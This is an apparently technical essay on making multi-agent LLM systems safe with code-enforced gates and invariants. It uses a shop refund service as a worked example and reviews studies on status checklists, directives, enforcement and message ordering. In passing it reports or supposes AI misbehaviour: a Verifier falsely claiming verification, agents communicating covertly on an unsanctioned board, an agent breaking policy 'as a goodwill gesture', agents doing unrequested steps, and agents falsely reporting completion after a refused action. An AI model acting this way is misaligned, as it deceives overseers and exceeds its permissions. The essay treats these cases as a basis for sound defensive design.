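A commit changes the shop's own records, whereas a payment changes the bank's, and no single write can do both. The gate therefore commits before it pays. If it paid first, a crash before the commit would leave a payment missing from the shop's records, and the next Payer could trigger a second one. In the commit, the gate sets the order's status to PAYING and records the intended payment of $40 for order 5512, with the key `refund-5512`.

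Suppose the gate crashes and, after restarting, finds an intention to pay but no receipt. It may have crashed before it contacted the bank, or the bank may have paid and the reply got lost. The shop's records look the same in both cases. If the gate does nothing, the customer may never get the money, and if it sends a new instruction, the customer may get it twice.

The gate solves this by repeating the instruction with the same idempotency key. If the bank has already carried out an instruction with that key, it returns the original result and doesn't pay again, so the gate can repeat the call any number of times.

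This works only if every attempt uses the same key, so the gate should create the key at the commit and not leave it to a model. If the Payer made up a new key for each attempt, the bank would treat each one as a new instruction. A human who takes over an escalated request also has to reuse the key. The bank must store keys for as long as the shop might retry, and it should reject any request that reuses a key with a different amount.

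Some tools don't accept such a key. As an alternative, *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* allows a compensating action, which makes up for a repeat afterward. An apology may be enough for a duplicate email, but no compensation can restore Invariant 2. If the payment tool offers neither keys nor a way to look up past payments, the gate should send an uncertain payment to a human instead of retrying it.

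The bank's reply, which includes the bank's own transaction number, is the receipt. Once the gate has stored the receipt, the status changes from PAYING to PAID. A claim by the Payer that it has paid does not affect the status, so the airline agent's announcement of a $686 refund would not have changed it either.

### Why the invariants hold whatever the models write

Sterling separates two rules that are easy to run together. The coordination protocol, $\pi$, picks an agent, shows it the part of the state that it may see, and collects its proposal. The commit discipline, $\kappa$, takes a proposal and produces the next state:

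$$\pi(s, \Pi, \omega) = (r, a) \qquad\qquad \kappa(s, a, t, \omega) = s'$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\Pi$ is the set of agents, $r$ is the role of the agent that $\pi$ picks, $a$ is the action it proposes and $t$ is the time.

The remaining symbol, $\omega$, stands for everything in a run that the program doesn't determine, including each model's replies, the results from tools and the order in which agents act. With $\omega$ fixed, the run is deterministic. A statement that is true for every possible $\omega$ is therefore true whatever the models write and whenever they act.

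In Agentic Redux, $\kappa$ computes the state that would result from accepting the proposal, then tests each invariant on that candidate state. If all the invariants hold, the candidate becomes the new state. Otherwise $\kappa$ keeps the old state and either rejects the proposal or sends it to a human, depending on which invariant failed. Each decision adds exactly one entry to a log that nobody can rewrite, so an auditor can see what the system refused and why.

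Let $Inv(s)$ mean that every invariant is true in state $s$, and let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the states of a run. Suppose that $Inv(s_0)$ is true, and that every transition the gate permits leads from a state where $Inv$ is true to another state where it is true. Then $Inv(s_n)$ is true for every $n$.

The proof is by induction. The claim is true for $s_0$ by assumption. Now suppose it is true for $s_n$, and a proposal $a$ arrives. If the gate rejects $a$, then $s_{n+1} = s_n$, and the invariants still hold. If the gate commits $a$, the transition is permitted, so the invariants hold in $s_{n+1}$. These are the only two cases, so the claim is true for every state.

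The proof uses no facts about the proposal $a$, so it holds whether $a$ is a sound request, a hallucination or something an attacker dictated. Sterling's formal version, most of which a language model drafted, covers these cases and bugs in the code that applies the changes.

For the refund service, the permitted transitions are few enough to check by hand. For a given order, let $v = 1$ if the order is verified and $v = 0$ if it isn't, and let $p$ be the number of payments released. The invariants are

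$$p \ge 1 \Rightarrow v = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p \le 1$$

An order starts with $v = 0$ and $p = 0$, which satisfies both. There are three permitted transitions:

- Verify sets $v$ to 1. This can't break either invariant.
- Pay requires $v = 1$ and $p = 0$, and sets $p$ to 1. Both invariants hold afterwards.
- Withdraw verification requires $p = 0$, and sets $v$ to 0. No payment exists, so both invariants hold afterwards.

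The condition on withdrawal is easy to forget because withdrawing a verification moves no money. Without the condition, the Verifier could withdraw its verification after the payment and leave the shop with a paid, unverified order, even though the gate had checked the payment correctly. The gate therefore has to check every action that could produce such an order, including those that look harmless.

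Agentic Redux catches this mistake automatically because it tests the resulting state, whatever kind of action produced it. Abebayew's rule guarantees the invariants only if the validity test is written so that every action it accepts preserves them.

The proof doesn't use $\pi$ either, so both invariants would hold even if a manager model decided which agent acts next. Fixing the order of the agents in code doesn't guarantee them if the payment tool runs whenever the Payer calls it.

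The proof covers only the shop's own records. The customer could still be paid more than once if the bank does not honour the idempotency key.

In Agentic Redux, a person who handles an escalated proposal may approve a change that breaks an invariant, so the guarantee holds only if no one does. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* describes a stricter system, in which a person can authorise a new action or a change to the rules, but the action must still pass the guard. A shop manager who wanted to give a customer a second refund out of goodwill would have to write an exception into Invariant 2. This takes more work, but an auditor can then find the exception in the rules.

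### When the Verifier lies

Suppose the Verifier proposes to mark order 5512 as verified without having looked it up, and the kettle was never on that order. The proposal parses, fits the schema, comes from the right agent and cites the current version, so the gate sets $v$ to 1. Relying on that value, the Payer proposes a refund, and the gate releases it.

Both invariants, as coded, held in every state, but $v = 1$ meant only that the Verifier had said so.

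Sterling states explicitly that the guarantee doesn't cover whether an invariant expresses the real policy. If it doesn't, the system will enforce it anyway and misbehave. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether facts from outside the system are correct. For example, one of Sterling's applications manages the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, and its gate checks that each report uses the official identification number on record. Ensuring that the recorded number is right is up to the surrounding program, which the theorem doesn't cover.

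The gate should therefore set $v$ to 1, meaning "verified", only when it has a receipt from the order database. The gate could run the lookup itself when the Verifier requests it, or the database could save its answers where the Verifier can read but not write them, and the Verifier could cite the relevant one. The gate then checks that the receipt is for order 5512, that it is recent, and that its contents satisfy the refund policy, such as the kettle having arrived within the past 30 days and cost at least $40. These checks prevent the Verifier from getting a refund verified by skipping the lookup or citing a receipt for another order.

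With this definition, Invariant 1 means that the shop never pays unless its database contains a record that meets the policy. This protection now depends on the database being right and on the Verifier having no permission to edit it, because an agent that can change orders could alter a record to meet the policy.

If the shop's policy consists entirely of dates and prices, a database query can do all of the Verifier's checking, and the shop could avoid paying for a model.

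The Verifier is useful where the policy requires judgment. Suppose the shop also refunds kettles that arrive broken. A receipt can show that the customer uploaded a photo and that the Verifier opened it, but not that the kettle in the photo is broken or belongs to the customer. Here, code can guarantee only that no payment goes out without a database record and a recorded judgment, which may be wrong. That is probably acceptable for $40. For larger sums, the shop could require a human's approval, and the gate can enforce that threshold reliably because code can check an amount.

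### What refusing cannot achieve

A gate that enforces both invariants can still leave every customer waiting. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that every mechanism of this kind, which watches a program's steps and stops it before it takes a forbidden one, can enforce only safety properties.

The argument rests on such a monitor having access only to the steps taken so far in the current run. If those steps break the rule, the monitor can't allow them even if a later step might fix the violation, because the program might stop at any moment. If a run breaks the rule, the monitor must also reject it after a finite number of steps. Any rule that fits these constraints is a safety property.

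Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. In the same way, the gate could refuse every proposal from the Payer except the refund it owes, and the Payer could still propose nothing.

Most gates for agents refuse a proposal without halting the run. In *Edit automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can also suppress individual actions or insert its own. A monitor that can do both is strictly more powerful than one that can only halt the program. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* classifies a gate that refuses a booking and lets the conversation continue as one that only suppresses. Such a gate can prevent a wrong action but can't force a right one, so the remaining failures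 are omissions.

Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a time limit in seconds if all it can do is halt the program, because the clock keeps running. The shop can enforce its progress rule only because the coordination layer can also insert an action, in this case writing ESCALATED itself.

The coordination layer could also insert a payment. If the database receipt meets the policy, $v = 1$ and $p = 0$, code can release the refund without waiting for the Payer. But the layer can't insert a judgment about a photo. When only a model or a human can supply the next step, it has to wait for one of them, ask another, or stop in an orderly way.

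*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this theory to agents with tools, drawing on later work that separates the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The refund gate can control payments, but it can only observe the passage of time, customers' messages and the bank's replies, so it cannot enforce any rule that depends on preventing them.

Blocking bad actions can help or hinder an agent's work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites systems that intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions but in most cases completed under 5% of tasks safely and correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which blocking raised success by preventing errors that the agent could not have undone.

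A monitor also can't enforce rules that concern more than a single run. Suppose the shop wants its replies to one customer to reveal nothing about another customer's orders. An agent replies, "We can't refund this." Whether this reveals anything depends on what the agent would have replied if the other customer's records had been different, and a monitor has access only to the reply that the agent sent. Schneider notes that monitors can handle such cases only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding a program to send any messages after it has read a file. This works, but also blocks harmless messages. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that guardrails for agents have the same limitation, so a series of actions can be unacceptable even though a guardrail correctly approved each one.

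To enforce Invariant 2 forever, the gate must keep a record of every order it has refunded. Schneider thought that real policies rarely need much storage, and this one needs only one entry per refunded order. If the shop deletes its records after two years, the guarantee lasts only two years, unless the gate also refuses refunds on orders older than that.

### A gate that agents cannot go around

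All of this assumes that the gate checks every action and that nobody has tampered with it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the conditions for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson's panel assumed that one of those people might be hostile and able to run their own programs. It proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user was allowed to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

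For the refund service, "always invoked" means that only the gate should hold the shop's credentials at the bank. If the Payer has a copy, it can bypass the gate. The designer also has to find every other way an agent could give a customer money or goods, such as issuing store credit or sending a free kettle. Schneider makes the same point about a rule against sending messages, which works only if the designer has identified all the ways to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

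Agents may also find ways to communicate with each other. In Sterling's mathematics they can't, because an agent is a function of its own part of the state and has no channel to any other agent. A real system has to enforce this isolation, and it may fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Secret messages between the Verifier and the Payer would not break the two invariants, because the induction holds however the agents arrive at their proposals. But the messages could defeat a rule that relied on two agents reaching their judgments independently.

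The gate is tamper-proof only if the agents cannot alter its rules, version numbers or receipts. This is harder to ensure with coding agents. If a coding agent can edit and deploy the repository that contains the gate, the safety of the invariants depends on how thoroughly the agent's changes are reviewed.

The size requirement rules out a language model as the gate. Sterling describes a common pattern in which developers ask a model whether a change is acceptable and then follow its answer. The model may be very accurate, but nobody can analyse it completely. Anderson objected similarly to an operating system of the day because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check. Anderson also saw little value in "tiger teams", experts hired to break into a system, because if they failed, the system's security was still unknown. Likewise, passing a thousand tests doesn't establish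 that a model is secure as a gate.

The refund gate's own logic has only three transitions and two invariants, so a programmer can check it in an afternoon, but the software underneath it is too long to check that quickly. Anderson treated any program exempt from the monitor's checks as part of the security mechanism. Here that would include the database that stores the version numbers and anything else that can write to the database directly.

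## Showing, telling or enforcing the state of a task

The refund gate makes a second payment impossible, but someone has to build it. Without the gate, the shop could show the Payer its existing record of refunded orders, or tell the Payer not to pay order 5512 again. Either way, the shop would rely on the Payer to act accordingly.

Zhang, Kweon and Han compared these options in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They kept the model, rules and tasks the same and varied only how the task state reached the agent.

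### The project and its state

The agent runs a purchasing project for one user. A brief lists the steps, such as signing a contract or ordering equipment, and which steps must come before others. The user asks for steps one at a time, often out of order. Partway through, the user cancels a step and changes what some of the others depend on.

Zhang and colleagues define the task state as $G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha)$. $V$ is the set of steps, and $E$ contains a pair $(u,v)$ whenever step $v$ requires step $u$. The set $\alpha$ contains any finished step that the user has explicitly told the agent to redo. The function $\sigma$ gives each step a status, which code works out from the record:

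$$\sigma(v) = \begin{cases} \text{CANCELLED} & \text{if the user has cancelled } v\\ \text{DONE} & \text{if a verified execution of } v \text{ exists}\\ \text{BLOCKED} & \text{if some step that } v \text{ requires is not DONE}\\ \text{TODO} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the user asks for a step, the agent should carry it out exactly once if the step is marked TODO or is in $\alpha$. Otherwise the agent should do nothing and explain why. The agent can fail by repeating a finished step, by carrying out a step that is cancelled, blocked or not the one requested, by skipping an open step, or by refusing a redo that the user ordered.

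In the main experiment, the agent has no tools. To carry out a step, it writes a line containing the step's code from the brief and the work-order number from the user's latest message. Zhang and colleagues call this line a booking. A program scores the bookings by exact string matching, so scoring doesn't require a model.

A generator produced the episodes, each 44 turns long. Every episode includes two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, a question about the cancelled step and one real order to redo something. An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes no errors. Most results come from running the same 128 episodes in every condition.

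### The trap turn

In one episode, the user asks on turn 15 for an insurance certificate for a delivery, and the agent books the step under work order W1941. On turn 20, the user asks the agent to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new work-order number, W7375, but doesn't ask for anything to be redone. Under the brief, the agent should then confirm that the step is done and book nothing.

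| Condition | What the agent had | What it did on turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The brief and the conversation so far | Booked the step again |
| Checklist | The same, plus an exact list of statuses that showed the step as DONE | Noted that the step was done, then booked it again |
| Directive | The brief, the conversation and an instruction not to redo the step | Cited the old work order and booked nothing new |
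| Enforcement | The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses bookings for finished, blocked or cancelled steps | Cited the old work order and booked nothing new |

A matcher, which is another call to the same model, identifies which step the user's message refers to. Code then looks up the status of that step and adds the corresponding directive to the message.

The enforcement condition always includes these directives. In this episode the gate had nothing to refuse, because the agent had already followed the instruction.

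To find out why an agent would ignore an accurate checklist, the researchers replayed 248 trap turns for Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, changing one thing at a time. With only the transcript, 21% of its replies repeated the finished step. Adding the checklist reduced this to 10%, and the directive to 1%. In 42 of the 52 repeats they examined, the reply never mentioned that the step was done. The agent checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead, as if the request were a new order. When the researchers deleted the agent's earlier booking from the conversation, the repeat rate rose to 79%, so the agent seems to have relied on that line more than on the checklist.

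The same mistake could easily happen with a refund. A customer who hasn't seen the money arrive might write "please sort out my kettle refund" two days after the shop has paid. The order is still verified, so a Payer that checks only the prerequisites will pay again.

### Results

The table shows the share of 10-step projects that the agent completed without an error. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before each reply. Qwen3.6-35B is a newer model with far fewer parameters.

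| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

When the models ran without reasoning, each stronger use of the state helped, though the checklist's small gain for the smaller model could be chance. The differences look larger than they would turn by turn, because one wrong turn fails the whole episode. Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the scored turns correctly with only the transcript and 99.9% with enforcement. An episode has about 16 scored turns, so if errors were independent, 91% per turn would make 22% of episodes error-free. The actual share was 38%, which suggests that errors cluster in the same episodes.

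With reasoning, most of the advantage disappeared. At 10 steps, no condition differed significantly from the next. On 15-step projects with more dependencies, the scores were 63%, 88%, 95% and 93%, and only the improvement from transcript to checklist was significant.

A clear rule can matter as much as a gate. The brief used for these results states that the agent performs each step once. An earlier version left this out, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model tested, succeeded in only 16 of 32 episodes with reasoning enabled and only the transcript to work from. With the sentence added, it succeeded in all 32. Some of the failures that look like forgetting therefore came from reasonable readings of an unclear brief. Even so, 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 9%, which is far too high for payments.

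### A second way of scoring

Sometimes an agent refuses a request but cites the booking line in its refusal. For example, it may write that a step is cancelled and that it will take no action, then give the code and the new work-order number. The main scoring counts this as carrying out the step. A second scoring, which Zhang and colleagues call decline-aware, uses fixed text patterns to detect such refusals and doesn't count them as bookings.

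Under the second scoring, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scores 50%, 79%, 90% and 98% on 10-step projects. Enforcement's lead over directives falls from 14 points to 8 and is no longer statistically significant. The checklist's score rises most, so many of its apparent failures were clumsy refusals.

The second scoring also weakens one of the paper's more surprising findings. In another condition, the agent kept its own list of statuses, which nobody checked, and did better than with the accurate checklist, at 70% against 55%. The paper suggests that writing a status down commits the agent to it more than reading one does. Under the second scoring, the two conditions barely differ, at 81% and 79%.

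The fairer scoring depends on the software that reads the agent's output. If the Payer writes "no refund is due" and attaches a valid payment request, a program that looks only for payment requests will pay. Real tools mostly remove this ambiguity, because an agent either calls a function or doesn't.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with tools, in 50 episodes per condition. Qwen3-235B scored 34%, 62%, 96% and 98%, and the gate never had to refuse a call.

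Qwen3.6-35B scored 52%, 58%, 88% and 88%. Directives and enforcement tied, but the agent behaved very differently under them. It repeated a finished step 53 times with directives and never with enforcement. Enforcement did not raise the success rate because the gate allowed other errors. When the user asked for a blocked step, the agent sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites itself and then the step. Each call was permissible when the agent made it, but the user had not asked for the prerequisites.

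A stricter gate, which also refused any step other than the one requested, scored 96%, though 50 episodes are too few to show that it was better. The refund service also lacks this check. If a customer asks about order 5512 and the Payer proposes to refund order 5513 instead, both invariants allow it as long as 5513 is verified and unpaid.

### What limits each condition

Checklists and directives help only if the agent follows them. On 15-step projects, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85.4% of the directives not to act, Qwen3-235B obeyed 94.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 180. An episode contained five or six of these directives, and Qwen3-235B disobeyed at least one in 17% of episodes.

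*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) also found that whether agents obey depends on the model. It tested how agents with access to a server responded to signals to stay out, slow down, warn their operator or halt. The signal to slow down had no measurable effect, and in 100 trials no agent passed a warning on to its operator. The paper concludes that reliably stopping a running agent requires enforcement.

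Enforcement prevents wrong actions even when an agent doesn't obey its directives, but it can't make the agent take the right ones. Moving the directives from the user's message to the system prompt, where an agent's standing instructions usually go, lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 84% to 39% with directives and from 98% to 66% with enforcement. Qwen3.6-35B's score with enforcement on 15-step projects fell from 97% to 26%. The gate still refused the wrong bookings, but the agents made too few of the right ones. By contrast, a trivial program that books whatever the user asks for scores at least 99% behind the gate, because it attempts every requested booking and the gate refuses the wrong ones.

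Enforcement also depends on the gate having the correct steps and dependencies. In the main experiment, a model reads the brief and writes these down, so the gate also enforces anything the model misread. Across 1,280 episodes with Qwen3-235B, the agent omitted an open step 68 times under enforcement. In 35 of these cases, the state machine had wrongly marked the step as blocked because a code was missing, a cancelled step was still listed as a prerequisite, or a dependency was circular. Code can detect all three errors without knowing the correct plan, and a simple validator flagged every episode in which they led to an omission.

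To see how much wrong state matters, the researchers damaged it on purpose by flipping DONE marks and deleting dependencies at random. Enforcement's success fell as follows:

| Average number of errors introduced per episode | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

A false DONE mark did the most harm. All 12 episodes in which it was the only error failed, compared with 7 of 14 for a lost DONE mark and none of 16 for a deleted dependency. In the false-DONE failures, the gate usually refused nothing. The agent failed because it followed an instruction that wrongly listed the step as done, and so left the work undone.

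Rebuilding the DONE marks from the stored record of accepted bookings would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the damage changed. This suggests that designers should compute a task's status from receipts whenever it is needed, rather than maintain it separately.

The matcher is the other weak point. It was almost perfect in the main experiment, where the requests used the generator's own wording. When another model rephrased them, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%, which reduced enforcement from 100% to 78% and directives from 92% to 58%, on 64 episodes. The transcript and checklist conditions did not change significantly.

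Nearly all the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher linked it to the wrong equipment step, which was already done or still blocked, and then produced an instruction not to act, which the agent followed. When the agent had only the transcript, it linked the phrase to the right step. The refund gate avoids this problem when a proposal contains an order number, but a model still has to work out which order number "the blue one" refers to.

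A refusal can also lead to a false report. In the main setup, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, after it had replied to the user. For Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused bookings looked completed in the conversation. When the gate reported the refusal before the agent wrote its final reply, this happened in none of 89 cases, and the success rate did not fall. The shop's gate should also report refusals before the agent replies, so that the agent doesn't tell customers their money is on its way after the gate has refused the payment.

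On 10-step projects under the original brief, the agent used about 8% fewer tokens with directives or enforcement than with the transcript alone, because its replies were shorter. The matcher's own calls would at most cancel out this saving. With the checklist, the agent used 34% more tokens, because every turn added a new copy to the conversation.

### Two outside benchmarks

The researchers next tried the same idea on tasks they had not designed. The airline tasks in tau2-bench come with a written policy on cancellations, changes and compensation, but the booking tools don't check most of it. A model turned the policy into 16 rules, and code tested each attempted change against those rules and the current database.

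Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4 to 26 points. The share of episodes with a wrongful change to the database fell from 54% to 35%. The remaining wrongful changes broke none of the coded rules, and many used the wrong details in an otherwise allowed call.

Weaker uses of the same rules raised the success rate nearly as much. The agent succeeded 52% of the time when shown the relevant facts and 49% when given a warning it could override by repeating the call, both within the margin of error of the gate's 54%. The conditions differed more clearly in how many rule-breaking changes went through: 26 with no help, 4 with the facts shown, 8 with the warning and none with the gate. In one case, a simulated customer insisted that a colleague had already promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the policy did not allow it but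 repeated the call "as a goodwill gesture".

For Qwen3.6-35B, the gate made no significant difference to success, which was 73% without it and 75.5% with it. This agent attempted something the rules forbade in only 3.5% of episodes, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Its typical error was to book the wrong flight or enter the wrong passenger details, which the policy rules cannot detect. Even so, the gate reduced rule-breaking changes from 7 in 200 episodes to none. Anyone who cares about Invariant 2 would want that reduction even if average success did not improve.

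The researchers checked the rules against the benchmark's reference solutions and corrected two. When a model compiled the policy again without those corrections, the new rules would have blocked 10 of 49 correct actions. Most of the extra blocks came from the model interpreting the policy more strictly the second time. A company that has a model write its rules should therefore test them on cases known to be correct before using them to block actions.

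Enforcement hurt performance on the second benchmark, *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), which adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week to measure whether an agent remembers to act at the right moment. Over seven simulated days, the agent must carry out each of 81 intentions when its cue appears. The cue may be an event in the story, a time on a clock that the agent must check, or information that it must look up. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tasks and false alarms.

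| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement of the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement of recorded status only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The difficulty here is recognising that a passage of text contains the cue, which a status field cannot do. The gate had to rely on the matcher, which for the smaller model recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate then refused about 21.5 actions per run, of which 16.8 were correct. These figures are averages over four runs of a single simulated week, so they may not apply to other scenarios.

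### When a gate is worth having

A gate can prevent a failure only if the agent attempts something that the recorded state shows to be wrong. Such attempts were common for Qwen3-235B on the airline tasks, and the rules were accurate, so the gate helped. They were rare for Qwen3.6-35B, so the gate could have raised success by a few points at most. A gate can also cause an episode to fail when its own information is wrong, which was a risk on PM-Bench because the gate there enforced guesses.

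*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a less favorable result for a different kind of gate on tau2-bench. Before each change, a language model read a digest of the conversation and decided whether the evidence supported the change. Under the strictest setting, the agent could redraft a rejected change twice before the gate blocked it. Agents running GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini made a forbidden change in 11.1% of episodes without gates, and adding gates did not reduce this significantly.

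The digest kept the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages, and it shrank to 8 messages if the result was too long. In one retail episode, the model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was pending. The order's status was at character 950 of the database's reply, so the digest had cut it off. In another episode, the digest had dropped the step in which the customer proved their identity. Im traced only a few episodes and did not measure how much of the overall result this defect explains. Still, the mistake is easy to make, and it supports having the gate read the database directly.

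This favours enforcing the refund service's two invariants, because they depend on an order number, a receipt and a count. A gate that enforced a model's interpretation of a kettle photo would risk the same harm as on PM-Bench.

### More than one agent

Zhang and colleagues tested one agent with one cooperative user and explicitly left multi-agent state out of scope. Directives would probably do worse in a team, because another agent could change the state between the instruction and the action, which nobody else could do in their main experiment. If two Payers worked on order 5512, both could receive an instruction to pay that was correct when issued, and the shop would pay twice if both obeyed. Nobody appears to have repeated the full four-way comparison with several agents, but some 2026 studies cover parts of it.

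Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how well a prohibition keeps its force when agents pass it on. A reviewer correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. A second model call wrote a handoff note, and an executor that could not see the full policy acted on the note. When the note carried the reviewer's finding directly, the executor never took the forbidden action. When the note passed the question of approval on to the executor without naming who had to give it, the prohibition lost its force in 76.7% of cases and the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Summarising the finding through several stages weakened it in 97.2% of cases, but the executor took the forbidden action in only 31.9%.

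The notes often still mentioned the missing approval, but as a formality to complete later. In this way, "order verified, pending photo of the damage" can lead to a payment. Restoring the full finding to a set of damaged notes reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Instructing the executor to check for authorisation reduced them to 1.6%, but left the note wrong for the next agent. The failure rates were high partly because the executor was told to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. Sun and colleagues tested only changes to what agents were shown and told, and did not include a gate that could block the action.

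*Institutional AI* (2026) compares telling with a form of enforcement. Its agents act as firms that might collude in a simulated market. They operate under no rules, a written ban on collusion in their prompts, or a system that monitors and penalizes them. Penalties give agents a reason not to collude, whereas a gate would make collusion impossible. Penalties may still be the best available option when the forbidden conduct is a pattern over many rounds that no single action reveals.

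*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) is the closest test of a real gate across agents. Coding agents working in parallel can each produce a change that works alone but fails when combined with another. In Nikolaev's system, code allows or blocks each write before the agent makes it. Over 30 pairs of tasks, each run three times, the share of pairs in which both tasks passed rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, and the share of changes that could be combined rose from 65.6% to 96.7%. The confidence interval for the first gain is very wide, from about 10 to 60 points. The gate also made the agents work mostly one after another, so the experiment shows more reliable results but doesn't show that the agents can still save time by working in parallel.

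## Fixing the order of messages between agents

Even when a gate keeps the shop's records correct, agents can get stuck waiting for each other, which computer scientists call a deadlock. Suppose Intake's instructions are to send the customer's photo once the Verifier confirms the order, and the Verifier's are to confirm the order once it sees the photo. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, and neither agent proposes anything that the gate would refuse. But nothing happens until the time limit runs out and the coordination layer escalates the request.

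Agents can also read messages in the wrong order. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, give an example with four participants:

1. The Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review.
2. If it does, the Planner sends the plan to the Reviewer, a human, who writes a critique and sends it to the Orchestrator.
3. In either case, the Planner sends the plan to the Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator.
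4. The Orchestrator writes a summary from the result and any critique.

An Orchestrator programmed in the obvious way, to process whichever message arrives first, could finish the summary without the critique. The Planner contacts the Executor without waiting for the critique, so a fast Executor can deliver its result before the Reviewer has opened the plan. The Orchestrator's record of the critique starts out as "no review", so the Orchestrator could conclude that the Planner had skipped the review. This can happen even when every message is correct, because the Orchestrator can't distinguish a skipped review from a slow one. A developer who tests the workflow with a stand-in reviewer that answers instantly may never see the problem.

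### One workflow for the whole team

Bollig and colleagues propose a method in which the developer writes a single global workflow and a program derives each agent's part from it. The workflow language is based on message sequence charts, diagrams that the International Telecommunication Union standardised for describing communication protocols. A chart has a vertical line for each participant, with time running downwards, and an arrow for each message.

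Formally, a chart is a set of event lists, one for each participant, that meets three conditions. Every message received matches one that another participant sent, the sender and receiver agree on its contents, and no event has to happen before itself. The deadlock over the photo breaks the last condition, because the photo and the confirmation would each have to come before the other.

A global workflow $P$ is built from six constructs:

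| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | Do nothing |
| $\text{msg } A(x) \to B(y)$ | $A$ sends $x$, and $B$ stores it as $y$ |
| $\text{act } A : y = f(x)$ | $A$ runs $f$ on $x$ and stores the output as $y$ |
| $P_1 ; P_2$ | $P_1$ followed by $P_2$ |
| $\text{if } c@B \text{ then } P_\top \text{ else } P_\bot$ | $B$ tests condition $c$ and chooses the branch |
| $\text{while } c@B \text{ do } P_{body} \text{ exit } P_{exit}$ | $B$ tests $c$ before each round and decides whether to continue |

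The function $f$ may be a call to a language model, a tool, ordinary code or a human decision. The language treats it as a black box with typed inputs and outputs, so we can prove things about the workflow without predicting what a model will write.

Each branch and loop has a named owner, written after the @ sign. Only the owner tests the condition, using information it holds itself. In the example, the Planner owns the decision about the review.

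The semicolon lets each participant start $P_2$ as soon as it finishes its own part of $P_1$, without waiting for the rest of the team, so the Executor can start work while the Reviewer is still reading.

A developer can't write the deadlock over the photo in this language. A single *msg* step covers both sending and receiving a message, so either the photo or the confirmation has to come first.

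### Deriving each agent's program

Projection turns the global workflow into one local program for each participant. Most of the rules are simple. For example, a message from $A$ to $B$ becomes a "send" in $A$'s program, a "receive" in $B$'s, and nothing in anyone else's.

Branches need more care, because the other participants can't see the owner's decision. Let $R$ be the set of participants, other than the owner $B$, that appear in either branch. Writing $\pi_A(P)$ for $A$'s part of workflow $P$, the rule for $\text{if } c@B \text{ then } P_\top \text{ else } P_\bot$ gives $A$ this program:

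$$
\begin{cases}
\text{if } c \text{ then } \big(\text{send } \top \text{ to all in } R;\ \pi_B(P_\top)\big) \text{ else } \big(\text{send } \bot \text{ to all in } R;\ \pi_B(P_\bot)\big) & \text{if } A = B\\[4pt]
\text{receive } z \text{ from } B;\ \text{if } z \text{ then } \pi_A(P_\top) \text{ else } \pi_A(P_\bot) & \text{if } A \in R\\[4pt]
\varepsilon & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The owner chooses a branch, announces the choice to every other agent that appears in either branch, and continues with its own part of the chosen branch. The other agents wait for the announcement and then follow the same branch. Agents that appear in neither branch ignore the choice.

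Applied to the review workflow, projection produces these programs:

| Participant | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide about the review. Announce the decision to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. Send the plan to the Reviewer or record that there was no review. Send the plan to the Executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the decision. If there is a review, receive the plan, write the critique and send it to the Orchestrator. |
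| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the decision. If there is a review, wait for the critique. Then wait for the result and write the summary. |

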